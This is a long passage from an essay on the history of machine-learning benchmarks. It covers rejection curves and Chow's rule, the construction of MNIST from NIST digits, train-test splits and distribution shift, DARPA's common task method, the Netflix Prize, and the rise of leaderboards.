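A buyer who could have people check a tenth of the digits would have been better off with AEG than with OCRSYS, although AEG made more than twice as many errors when it had to answer every time. This is because OCRSYS's confidence values barely separated its mistakes from its correct answers. The slopes of the curves imply that only about 5% of the first digits it would have rejected were errors, compared with about 60% for AEG. No entrant came close to the ideal of rejecting only errors, which would let a system with a raw error rate of 3.5% reach zero by rejecting 3.5% of the digits.

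But the report already gave more prominence to the forced answers. Its main list of results shows each system's error rate with no rejections, and the executive summary quotes only accuracy without rejection. Some participants were unhappy with this kind of scoring. One proposed averaging the error rate over all rejection rates, using the area under the curve. Another objected to any ranking by a single measurement, and a third wanted tests of whether systems reject things that are not characters. These were individual suggestions, not the majority view.

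### From two charts to one column

In the mid-1990s, *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a comparison of classifiers by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, still reported the share of digits each method had to reject to reach a given error rate, but only "when available". MNIST, a remix of NIST's digits, came with *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues. One chart in this paper shows raw error rates, and another, covering only some of the methods, shows the share of test digits each must reject to bring its error rate down to 0.5%. LeCun and colleagues remarked that in many applications this share matters more than the raw error rate.

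The second chart contained information that the first did not. One experiment tested two replacements for the last layer of LeNet-4, a network with an error rate of 1.1%. Neither replacement improved the error rate, but both reduced the number of digits the network had to reject. Both versions would have been more useful to a bank, but a reader who saw only the error rates would have concluded that the work had achieved nothing.

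By February 1999, the MNIST website had a table of results whose only measure of performance was the test error rate. The table became the standard place to look up how well a method did on MNIST, and researchers who wanted their results listed there had no reason to report anything else.

### Why refusals disappeared

Nobody seems to have recorded a reason, so any explanation is an inference. The most natural one is that post offices and banks needed to know both how often a machine refused to answer and how often it was wrong, because they paid people to handle the refusals and also paid for the mistakes. A researcher who downloads MNIST has neither expense.

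The 1998 paper offers a good test of this idea because it covers a commercial product as well as a benchmark. LeCun and colleagues reported that their check reader read 82% of machine-printed business checks correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. The bank considered such a reader economically viable once it could read half of the checks with less than 1% error, leaving the rest to human operators. They therefore routinely reported refusals when a customer had to pay for them, but left them out of the public table a few months later. The evidence for the census is weaker, because Wilkinson and colleagues don't discuss what correcting rejected characters would have cost, although somebody would presumably have had to type them in.

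Cost can't be the whole explanation, however. The Census Bureau had an obvious practical interest in refusals, yet the 1992 report still presented forced-answer results first. Refusals are also awkward to report. The 1989 paper gave the share of rejections needed for 1% error and the 1998 paper the share needed for 0.5%, so a reader can't compare the two. Any such target also stops distinguishing between methods once they can meet it without refusing anything, and the best method in 1998 already had a raw error rate of 0.7%. A full curve avoids this problem, but two curves can cross, as those of OCRSYS and AEG did, and then no single method can be ranked first.

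Collecting the extra data was also a nuisance. In 1992, several entrants sent their confidence and rejection files in the wrong format, and the organizers had to ask for them again and accept them after the deadline. Calculating an error rate required only a list of answers. I don't think one cause explains the change, but two fit together well. A single number was easier to collect and rank, and no benchmark users were losing money because of it.

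### What the reject option could not catch

Restoring the reject option would not by itself have removed the closed-world assumption. Chow's rule is designed for uncertain inputs that fall between known classes, such as a digit that could be a 4 or a 9, not for what Boult and colleagues call unknown inputs. With $t = 0.1$, the machine would still call the fox from the first section a dog, because it gives that label a probability of 99.9%. It would refuse only if an error were penalized about a thousand times as heavily as a refusal.

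Chow's mathematics assumes a closed world. The prior probabilities of the listed characters sum to one, and his proof that the rule is optimal begins by deleting every observation that none of those characters could have produced. He also described an error-free machine, which answers only when exactly one character could have produced the observation. He assumed that in every other case two or more characters could have produced it, and did not consider the case in which none could.

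Some of the rules that engineers used were a little more open than Chow's. The postal network of 1989 refused to answer if its highest output was too low, and its ten outputs did not have to sum to one, so it could in principle reject a shape that resembled no digit. But every image in its test set was labeled as a digit, including the badly cut fragments, so the published 9% doesn't show how well this worked. For the 1998 chart, LeCun and colleagues based refusals only on the gap between the two highest scores. That gap can be large even for a meaningless squiggle if it looks more like a 7 than like any other digit.

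The problem mattered in practice because software that cuts a line of handwriting into characters often cuts in the wrong place. LeCun and colleagues asked whether the right half of a 4 should count as a 1 or as no character. This is why the participant in 1992 who wanted tests on non-characters called them extremely important for reading whole fields of a form.

### The return as selective classification

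Researchers revived the reject option in the 2010s under the name selective classification. They measure coverage, the share of inputs a system answers, and risk, usually the error rate on those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. When risk is this error rate, the curve is the one from the 1992 conference with the horizontal axis reversed, so that 10% rejection becomes 90% coverage. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, much as one of the conference participants had proposed.

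Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied the idea to ImageNet in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017). The user picks an acceptable error rate, and their method uses a separate set of labeled examples to find a confidence threshold that meets it with high probability. This avoids the weakness of the 1989 result, whose thresholds came from the test set. On ImageNet, they could guarantee a top-five error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while answering almost 60% of the images. Top-five error counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's top five guesses. The guarantee covers only inputs from the same source as the labeled examples, so it doesn't apply to images of unknown classes.

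A user can also set other goals, such as the lowest risk at a fixed coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* connects such versions of the problem to Chow's model, in which each refusal carries a penalty, and shows that the best strategy has essentially the same form in each. The system refuses the inputs with the highest expected loss and gives its best answer to the rest. This depends on ranking the inputs correctly, from the safest to the most doubtful.

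Researchers were still working on that ordering in 2025, when tests of language models were also starting to address refusals, which they called abstention. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), Stephan Rabanser and Nicolas Papernot studied the gap between a real system's curve and the curve of a system that ranks its inputs perfectly. They found that a popular remedy, rescaling the confidence values to match the true error rates, usually does little to close the gap because it rarely changes the order. Rescaling would not have helped OCRSYS either, because its confidence values mixed its mistakes in with its correct answers.

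## How training and test data came to be drawn from one pool

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee holds only for images from the same source as their labeled examples. Nearly every statistical claim about a benchmark score has the same condition, and researchers usually meet it by drawing the training and test sets from one pool. MNIST's creators had the data to test systems on a different source, but they had a good reason to draw both sets from one pool instead.

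### The first splits

In the dispute over Highleyman's characters, Bledsoe trained his method on samples from 40 of the writers and tested it on samples from the other 10. Orr and Kang think this is probably the first documented train-test split. Early researchers often had so few examples that they designed and tested a machine on the same ones. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned against this mistake in a 1973 textbook, which *Datasets* quotes.

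Bledsoe's method shows why testing a program on its training data is a mistake. The program compared each character with the states it had recorded during training, so a character from the training set would match its own class on all 75 pairs of photocells. The program could misread it only if another class also matched on all 75. On characters from the ten new writers, it got about 40% right.

Bledsoe divided the data by writer, so his test measured how well the method read the handwriting of new people. But the test writers came from the same group as the training writers, since Highleyman and Kamentsky had recruited all 50 and put their characters through one scanner. Chow later used the same 40 writers for training and 10 for testing, and got 41.7% of the characters wrong, compared with about 60% for Bledsoe.

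Highleyman (1962), in *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments*, formalized the practice. He divided an experiment into a design phase, in which the experimenter sets up the machine using sample patterns, and a test phase, which uses different patterns. Experimenters usually took the share of test patterns that the machine misread as an estimate of its true error probability. To judge how good this estimate was, Highleyman worked out confidence intervals for several published results. He also concluded that, when the total number of samples is fixed, the test share should never be smaller than the design share. Bledsoe had earlier used only a fifth of his data for testing, and most later benchmarks also used less data for testing than for design.

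### Where the mathematics needs a single source

To see what a test score can guarantee, suppose someone tests a finished classifier on $n$ inputs. Let $X_i$ be one if the classifier gets input $i$ wrong and zero otherwise. The measured error rate $\hat{e}$ is the average of the $X_i$. The true error rate $e$ is the probability that the classifier errs on an input from some source $D$, such as the mail passing through one post office.

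If the test inputs are independent draws from $D$, every $X_i$ has the expected value $e$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between zero and one, then limits the chance that the measured rate is far off:

$$P(|\hat{e} - e| \geq \varepsilon) \leq 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin $\varepsilon$:

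$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test inputs, this is the square root of 3.689 / 20,000, or about 0.0136. The measured error rate is therefore within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. This holds for any classifier and any source, because the calculation doesn't depend on what the inputs look like. The margin is also cautious, since the usual approximation gives only 0.2 points for a measured error rate near 1%.

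However, the guarantee applies only to $D$. If the post office starts to handle mail from another country, the old test still gives a good estimate of the error rate on the old mail, but it gives no upper bound on the error rate on the new mail. As with unknown classes, a larger test set doesn't help.

The inputs must also be independent. Bledsoe's ten test writers produced 360 characters, which would give a margin of about 7 points if the characters were independent draws. But characters in one person's handwriting tend to be hard or easy together, and only the writers were separate draws. Applying the inequality to the ten writers' average error rates gives a margin of 43 points. The real uncertainty was probably between the two.

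The calculation also assumes that the designer chose the classifier before seeing the test data. Training instead searches many classifiers for one that does well on the data at hand. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, studied when one sample gives good estimates for a whole class of events at once. For a finite number of classifiers $M$, adding up their chances of a bad estimate replaces 40 in the formula with $40M$. For a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, the margin grows from 1.4 to about 3.0 points. Vapnik and Chervonenkis extended this to infinite classes by counting the different ways a class can divide a sample. Their result still requires independent trials with fixed probabilities.

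In 1984, Leslie Valiant added a limit on computing time. In his model of learning, examples are drawn from an arbitrary distribution, and the learner must find, in a reasonable number of steps, a rule that is very likely to be accurate on that same distribution. The model is attractive to theorists because they don't have to describe the distribution, which would be hopeless for handwriting or photographs. They only have to assume that it stays the same between training and testing.

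Bledsoe's split came before both theories, so they can't have started the practice, but they gave researchers a strong reason to continue it. Both theories require new inputs to resemble the training data. A benchmark designer can meet this condition by making the test data resemble the training data. This is much easier than checking whether the inputs in use resemble it, but only that check tells a user anything about those inputs.

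### NIST's two groups of writers

The 1992 conference on reading census forms, which also produced the rejection curves described earlier, took its training and test characters from different groups of people. NIST supplied training characters from forms that permanent Census field workers had filled in and returned to their employer. The test characters came from similar forms that 500 high-school students filled in during class. Entrants could also train on their own data.

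Most participants noticed that the test characters looked different and seemed harder, and one of them suggested a cross-check. As Wilkinson and colleagues describe, NIST took digits from 500 workers and 500 students and divided each group into ten blocks of 50 writers. It trained a classifier on 450 writers from one group, then tested it on writers from the same group whom it had held back, and on writers from the other group. The error rates were as follows:

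| Trained on | Tested on workers' digits | Tested on students' digits |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' digits | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| Students' digits | 3.5% | 3.8% |

If NIST had used only the workers' digits, an ordinary split would have given an error rate of 1.7%. The same classifier's error rate on the students' digits was 6.8%, four times as high. The Hoeffding margin for 10,000 digits is 1.4 points, so chance can't explain the gap of 5.1 points. The 1.7% was a sound estimate for the workers' digits, but they were the wrong test if the aim was to read forms from the public. Wilkinson and colleagues thought that the students' attitude to filling in a form was probably closer to the general population's.

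When the classifier was trained on the students' digits instead of the workers', its error rate on the workers' digits doubled, so those digits weren't simply easier. Its error rate was then about the same on both groups. NIST concluded that the students' digits covered most of the workers' styles and some others. One of the others was the European seven with a bar through it, which was far more common among the students. When Kodak added crossed sevens to its training data, its system's error rate on the test fell from 4.7% to 4.1%. If the test had used more workers' digits instead, Kodak would have had much less reason to look for this fault.

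The reason for the difference between the groups is less clear. The workers who returned their forms may have been unusually careful, since 1,300 of the 3,400 didn't return them. But NIST also used an older program to cut the workers' forms into characters, and it recovered about 9% fewer digits than the newer program did from the same number of students' forms. If the older program failed mostly on messy or touching digits, the workers' set was clean partly because the software had left out the hard cases. For capital letters, classifiers made more errors when trained on one group and tested on the other (19.4% and 19.3%) than when trained and tested on the same group (14.2% for workers and 16.5% for students). Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the explanation based on different writers "has not been proven".

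They were more definite in their advice to buyers, whom they told to test any system on data from their own application.

### How MNIST mixed the two groups

MNIST used the same digits but removed the difference between training and test data. Digits from 250 of the students went into the training set and digits from the other 250 went into the test set, and workers' digits brought each set up to 60,000. The experiments used only 10,000 of the test digits, half from students and half from workers. The full version would have met Highleyman's rule that the test set be at least as large as the training set, but the version that became standard has six training digits for every test digit.

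LeCun and colleagues reasoned that sensible conclusions can be drawn from learning experiments only if the result does not depend on which part of the complete set is used for training and which for testing. NIST's arrangement did not meet this requirement. In NIST's cross-check, the same learning method had an error rate of 6.8% when trained on workers' samples and tested on students', and 3.5% when the two were swapped.

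This was a good argument for the purpose of the 1998 paper, which was to find out which methods learn shapes best from examples. Under NIST's arrangement, one method might beat another because it happened to cope with crossed sevens, which it had hardly seen in training. It was also unclear whether a test on the students' digits would measure robustness to new people or to a new character-cutting program. Mixing removed this confusion and gave the networks more varied training data, which the conference participants had wanted. LeCun and colleagues also kept the writers in the training and test sets separate, so a good score on MNIST does show that a network can read the handwriting of people it hasn't encountered.

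MNIST no longer had an equivalent of the 6.8%. Every test writer belongs to a group that supplied about half of the training digits, so the benchmark can't measure how well a system reads digits from a new group. In the same paper, LeCun and colleagues wrote that the more relevant measure of performance is the error rate in the field, estimated on a separate test set. By the Hoeffding argument, the MNIST test set estimates this rate only for a field in which half of the digits come from Census workers and half from high-school students, a mix that no bank has among its customers.

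Because the test set mixed students and workers, its average error rate also hid the difference between them. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) traced the test digits to their writers and found that just 48 workers had written the workers' half. These digits are very clean and add little to the total error. In one of the paper's experiments, a version of LeCun's network had an error rate of 0.82% on the whole test set, which is the kind of figure that gets published. If all its errors were on the students' half, its error rate on students would be 1.64%.

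The makers could have made the comparison both fair and realistic. They could have kept the mixed training set and reported errors on workers and students separately, or added a second test on a group that was absent from training. Either change would have made the results table longer, and the second would have needed more data.

### What happened on new test sets

Yadav and Bottou also reconstructed the 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had left out. The exact procedure had been lost, so they repeatedly adjusted their own image processing until its output matched the known MNIST digits almost pixel for pixel. This gave them a large, unused test set from the same pool as a very heavily used one, which is rare. The network that misclassified 0.82% of the standard test set misclassified 1.08% of the reconstructed digits, or about 26 more per 10,000.

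Other methods also tended to do slightly worse, which Yadav and Bottou took as a sign that 25 years of experiments on the same 10,000 digits had made published scores a little too high. I am less sure of the cause. Most of the differences were within the margins of error, and their agreement across methods is weak evidence because every method was tested on the same two sets of digits. All of the methods would do better on the standard set if it was slightly easier from the start, which is quite possible because half of its digits came from only 48 people.

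The drop was much larger for photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model in their study fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. *Datasets* puts the loss at about five years of progress in image classification.

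The new ImageNet test had 10,000 images and the old one 50,000, so the Hoeffding margins are 1.4 and 0.6 points. Sampling error can't account for an 11-point drop in accuracy. Newer models didn't lose more than older ones, although their designers had had more time to fit them to the old test images, which suggests that such fitting didn't cause the drop either. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

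Small differences in how test images are selected can change measured accuracy. Recht and colleagues tried to match their new test set to the original on the share of online workers who agreed that an image showed its class. When they instead chose the images with the highest agreement, average accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a flaw in the matching. When only a few workers check each image, some ambiguous images get high agreement by luck, and a procedure that selects for agreement includes them. After the researchers corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The correction makes the models look better, but it doesn't make their published accuracy any more likely to hold on another dataset, because a subtle difference in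 how people checked the photographs had changed the score by more than most new methods do.

*WILDS* (2021), by Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues, collected ten datasets with a realistic distribution shift, meaning a difference between the training data and the data in use. In one of them, the task is to detect whether a small patch of lymph-node tissue contains a tumor. A standard model trained on patches from three hospitals' slides was 93.2% accurate on other patches from the same slides but only 70.3% accurate on slides from a new hospital. The two classes were the same at every hospital, but hospitals differ in how they stain and scan tissue, among other things. A test split from the first three hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

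*WILDS* also measured the effect of mixing sources. One dataset contains images of cells from many laboratory batches, and the model must identify which genetic treatment the cells received. When the test images came from batches that weren't in the training set, a standard model got 29.9% right. When Koh and colleagues moved some images from those batches into the training set, it got 39.8%. The makers of MNIST did much the same with the students' digits, but for *WILDS* both results are public. These gaps are weak evidence of how often shifts cause trouble, because Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets in which they did.

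### Why rankings held up better than scores

In most of these studies, the systems' ranking changed far less than their scores. On the recovered MNIST digits, two of the older methods had the same best settings as on the standard test set. On the new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, the models that had done better on the original test sets generally still did better, and accuracy on the new sets was close to a linear function of accuracy on the old ones.

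Part of the explanation is statistical. When two classifiers face the same test inputs, only the inputs on which exactly one of them errs can separate them. Yadav and Bottou give an example in which classifier A makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and classifier B makes 170. A alone is wrong on 40 digits, and B alone on 10. If the two were equally good, each of these 50 digits would be equally likely to count against either, like a coin toss. The difference in standard deviations is

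$$\frac{40 - 10}{\sqrt{40 + 10}} \approx 4.2$$

This is strong evidence that B is better. Yadav and Bottou calculate that the conclusion would hold even if this were one of about 4,500 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments on the same digits, the 95% confidence interval for A's error rate is 1.5% to 2.5%, which includes B's 1.7%. A test set can therefore remain useful for choosing between systems long after it stops giving reliable estimates of their error rates.

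This argument covers chance differences between samples from one source, but it doesn't explain why model rankings should hold when the source changes. The evidence that they can is empirical. *Accuracy on the Line* (John Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared many image models on their original test data and on shifted data. For many shifts, including some from *WILDS*, a model's accuracy on the original data predicted its accuracy on the shifted data very well. Accuracy was often much lower on the shifted data, so a user could rely on the leaderboard's ranking but not on its accuracy figures.

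The relationship was weak for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10 images and for the tumor data in *WILDS*. The tumor exception matters because anyone choosing a model for a new hospital would want a reliable ranking.

The ranking can also fail when systems learn from different data. In NIST's cross-check, the classifier trained on workers' digits beat the one trained on students' digits when tested on workers' digits, but lost to it on students' digits. A more dramatic example is CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. Alec Radford and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP matched a standard ImageNet network on the original test, where both scored 76.2%, but got 60.2% right on sketches of the same kinds of objects, compared with 25.2% for the standard network.

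Changing the task is even riskier. *Datasets* points out that support vector machines, a rival method, competed well with neural networks on NIST's digits, which was one reason interest in neural networks declined in the 1990s. On ImageNet, neural networks were clearly superior.

Research from 2025 supports the finding about rankings but also narrows it. Hardt's book on benchmarks treats rankings, rather than absolute scores, as the result most likely to carry over to other data. But Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), found that a strong overall correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted test sets can hide large groups of inputs with the opposite pattern. They searched the shifted test sets of several popular benchmarks for images on which models with higher original accuracy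 did worse, and these subsets sometimes made up more than half of the shifted test set. This shows that the average can favor a model that is worse for a particular hospital or group of people, although users might not encounter such inputs in the same proportions, since the search looked specifically for reversals.

Language models raise the problem of different training data in a new form, because each company trains on its own collection, which may include far more material resembling one benchmark than another. Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Moritz Hardt tested a remedy in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). For each of 24 benchmarks, they gave 61 models the same additional training before scoring them. Different benchmarks had often ranked the models in conflicting orders, but the rankings agreed much more after this training. The extra training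 partly restores the old arrangement, in which every competitor learned from the same pool as the test. The resulting rankings therefore measure how well models can adapt to a benchmark, and the top model may not be the best one for someone who uses the models as released.

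## How shared tasks and leaderboards made these choices the norm

There were sensible local reasons for the fixed class list, the forced answer and the single pool of data, but in the early 1980s AI researchers did not have to adopt any of them. Many never tested their programs on shared data. This changed when funders, and later companies and conference reviewers, started asking for a score on a shared test. Anyone who wanted a score had to accept the test's class list, scoring rule and data split.

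### DARPA's speech program

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, was AI's main funder for decades but had little idea whether its money was achieving anything. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses 45 interviews and archives to describe how the agency gave large grants to a few elite laboratories and asked for little in return. Its program managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. According to an official history, they judged it partly by the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

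Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote that it attracted money through glamour and deceit, much like schemes for "turning water into gasoline". American funding for it largely stopped until the mid-1980s.

DARPA then restarted speech research with what became known as the common task method. The funder picks a task, such as transcribing spoken sentences, and pays for recordings with correct transcripts, which every team uses to train its system. A body with no stake in the result, in this case NIST, tests the systems on recordings that the teams have not heard and computes one agreed score for each. The teams then have to explain their methods to one another. *Datasets* credits the idea to Charles Wayne, who managed the 1986 speech program. Koch and Peterson trace it to another DARPA manager, Allen Sears, and credit Wayne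 with organizing the first competition in 1987.

That competition had only two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University's system relied on hand-written rules, while the company BBN's used a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely one sound is to follow another. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical approach won easily, so a crude score settled a dispute that had gone on for years.

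The program appealed to funders. The computational linguist Kenneth Church, quoted in *Datasets*, explains that funding could start because the program was "glamour-and-deceit-proof", and continue because funders could measure progress. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) argues that DARPA could not have funded any other kind of program at the time. Wayne and the linguist Mark Liberman later called the method "powerful, efficient, and easy to administer", according to a summary by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. Wayne was not a neutral judge of his own program, but it kept its funding for decades.

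Researchers were less keen at first, and one complained that being tested was like being back in first grade. Church recalls that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Liberman said at the 2011 AAAS meeting that a safeguard against fraud had turned out to be a very good way to spread technical ideas and let newcomers in.

Testing every hour is practical only if a program does the scoring. The usual measure in speech recognition is the word error rate:

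$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of words the system got wrong, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added, and $N$ the number of words in the correct transcript. Dropping "not" from an order counts as much as dropping "the". Leaving out a doubtful word also counts as much as getting it wrong, so a system should always guess when it is certain that a word was spoken. In Chow's rule, this means the penalty for a refusal is $t = 1$.

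The tasks had closed lists too. An early DARPA test used queries about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The speakers read prepared sentences, so nobody used a word outside the systems' vocabulary.

TIMIT, a speech dataset funded by DARPA's program, also shows how the makers of a test decide what it leaves out. It is named after Texas Instruments and MIT, and a first version came out on CD-ROM in December 1988. It contains about five hours of speech from 630 people, each reading ten sentences. *Datasets* reports that most of the speakers worked for Texas Instruments, 70% were men, 92% were white, and all were native speakers of American English. The makers also recorded a few people with foreign accents or unusual speech or hearing, but left them off the disc. There may have been too few of them for a reliable separate score. But the omission meant that users of the disc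 could not test a recognizer on these recordings, even though such speech would occur in real use and be difficult to recognize.

### Prizes and public rankings

Only invited teams could enter DARPA's competitions. Orr and Kang call the Netflix Prize the third formative moment in the history of benchmarking, after the common task method, because it turned benchmarking into an open contest. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by mail, offered $1 million for a 10% improvement on its own program for predicting how customers would rate films. Over nearly three years, 5,169 teams made 44,014 submissions.

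Netflix released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by some 480,000 subscribers. It withheld about three million more, using half for a running leaderboard and the other half to choose the winner, so a team that had only tuned its system to the leaderboard half would lose its advantage in the final ranking.

This was a careful design, but the test covered only films that subscribers had chosen to rate. The released ratings cover about 1.2% of possible subscriber-film pairs. A recommendation program has to choose from the rest, which probably differ because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like. The contest thus had the limitation described in the previous section, because its training and test data came from one pool and the program would be used on pairs outside it. Netflix's engineers wrote in 2012 that they had never used the full winning system, because its extra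 accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work.

After the prize ended, Kaggle, a company founded in 2010, ran hundreds of such competitions for other organizations before Google bought it in 2017. Orr and Kang describe one from late 2023 that drew 2,516 teams and more than 38,900 entries. The task was to tell whether a student or a language model had written an essay. Those were the only two classes, although many real essays are drafted by a student and revised by a chatbot.

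The annual ImageNet competition, held from 2010 to 2017, did the most to establish leaderboards in research. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate more than ten percentage points below any rival's. Koch and Peterson point out that its design was close to that of LeCun's 1989 network. The main novelty was training it on graphics cards, which made it possible to use 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. The leaderboard made the importance of this change clear to everyone, even though it might have held little interest for a theorist. According to Koch and Peterson, the major machine learning conferences came to treat a record score as nearly necessary for acceptance, though not sufficient.

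From 2018, the website Papers with Code gathered these rankings in one place. It linked papers to their software and listed the best results for each task and dataset. One of its creators, cited by Coursera, gave a total of more than 18,000 papers, 1,500 leaderboards and 1,000 tasks, and the site later grew much larger. Anyone could add a result from a public paper. Each entry needed a task, a dataset and a score, so a paper whose main contribution was a curve or an argument was hard to add.

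Facebook, now Meta, took over Papers with Code, the main catalogue of machine learning rankings, and closed it in July 2025. According to *Papers with Code · Shutdown record* by CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace it, the old address redirected to Hugging Face and nobody maintained the rankings. The old data remained available. The practice of ranking systems continued, and in 2026 an engineer at Hugging Face was rebuilding the site, with AI agents reading the papers and compiling leaderboards for him to check.

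### What fits on a leaderboard

Closed tests are easier to run as leaderboards, and that was enough to make the closed-world assumption the norm without anyone having to choose it for benchmarks in general. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) quotes Benjamin Recht's remark that machine learning research works like a huge genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible". Hill climbing means making a small change, keeping it if the score rises, and repeating. This requires a single score to raise, a test that stays the same so that scores can be compared over time, and automatic scoring so that evaluating a new attempt takes almost no effort.

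A test with unknown classes doesn't fit well on a leaderboard that ranks systems by a single score. It needs at least two scores, one for naming known classes and one for flagging unknown ones, and a system can get better at one while getting worse at the other. The organizers can combine the two scores, but then they have to decide what share of the test should be unknown and which unknowns to include.

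Suppose system A names 95% of known animals correctly and system B names 93%. The organizers make 20% of the test images unknown, count a flagged unknown as a correct answer, and consider two sets of unknowns:

| Unknown images | A flags | B flags | A's total score | B's total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes and wolves | 40% | 70% | 84.0% | 88.4% |
| Street scenes | 98% | 90% | 95.6% | 92.4% |

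B wins with the first set and A wins with the second. A would win even with foxes and wolves included if they made up less than about 6% of the test. The maker of the losing system could reasonably object to any of these choices.

The choice of known classes is as open to dispute as the choice of unknowns, but researchers inherited the known classes along with years of published scores. A new set of unknowns has no such scores, and a public leaderboard usually has no organization with DARPA's authority to make researchers use it.

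Freezing the test also makes it hard to keep unknown classes unknown. Once the organizers publish a test that uses foxes and wolves as the unknowns, developers can collect pictures of both animals and train on them. Someone therefore has to keep the unknown classes secret or keep replacing them, and both options cost money and weaken comparisons with older results. A benchmark that tests only known classes avoids this problem and can stay public for a decade while still ranking systems fairly well.

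Other two-number measures also became less common. Koch and Peterson write that early machine learning papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced it. The error-reject curve disappeared from the MNIST results in much the same way.

### How concentrated benchmarking became

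*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measures how far researchers relied on the same few datasets. It uses the Papers with Code catalogue as of June 2021, which listed 4,384 datasets. Its analysis of concentration covers 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as recognizing faces or judging the sentiment of a review.

For each task, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If dataset $i$ has $x_i$ uses, there are $n$ datasets, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses, then

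$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

The first factor corrects for small samples. The coefficient is zero if researchers use all the datasets equally and one if they use only one. For example, five datasets with 58, 20, 11, 6 and 5 uses have a coefficient of 0.60, which was also the median across tasks in 2020. After adjusting for the size and age of each task, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The rise was smaller in language research than elsewhere.

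In most tasks, the majority of papers used datasets created for other tasks, even though researchers in most tasks had created more datasets than they had borrowed. Bernard Koch gave a social explanation in AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). He said researchers may know of a more suitable dataset but need a widely recognized one to make their paper look legitimate. He added that about 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use.

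Researchers who borrow a dataset usually adopt its class list and split too, so these findings bear on the closed-world assumption. They also suggest that building an open-set dataset would not be enough to change practice, because researchers were already building datasets that few others used. But the data largely left out research without a benchmark, because Papers with Code collected benchmark results. Koch also stressed that the study measured a risk and did not show that any of the feared harms had occurred.

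Koch and Peterson argue that AI research became a monoculture, partly because of benchmarks. They searched about 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences, published between 1993 and 2018, for keywords belonging to five approaches to AI. The number of papers on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, while the number on the other approaches stayed roughly level in a fast-growing field. If researchers are rewarded for record scores, the safest career move is to make a slight improvement to the current best system. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power guarantees some improvement, whereas nobody can predict an intellectual breakthrough.

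The publication counts show when the change happened, but they can't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of cheap graphics cards and large datasets, which came at the same time. Koch and Peterson's history is evidence against benchmarks as the sole cause. Accuracy was already the dominant measure in the 1990s and 2000s, but decision trees, support vector machines and Bayesian models all flourished because none was far ahead of the rest.

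*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later version of their paper, gives a more convincing explanation, a symbiosis between benchmarks and large neural networks. Benchmarks reward accuracy, and these networks are uniquely good at it. The networks are also so hard to understand that other researchers struggle to judge them by reasoning about how they work, so the field depends even more on benchmarks. In such a field, a system that can detect when it can't answer reliably earns credit for that ability only if a benchmark measures it.

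### The case for leaderboards

Moritz Hardt, whose book on benchmarks is cited earlier, accepts nearly all of the criticism. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he lists the complaints that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and favor large companies, and replies, "All of this is true." But the field has made real progress, mostly by competing on leaderboards, so he thinks critics also need to explain why benchmarks worked. He argues that they worked because they produce reliable rankings.

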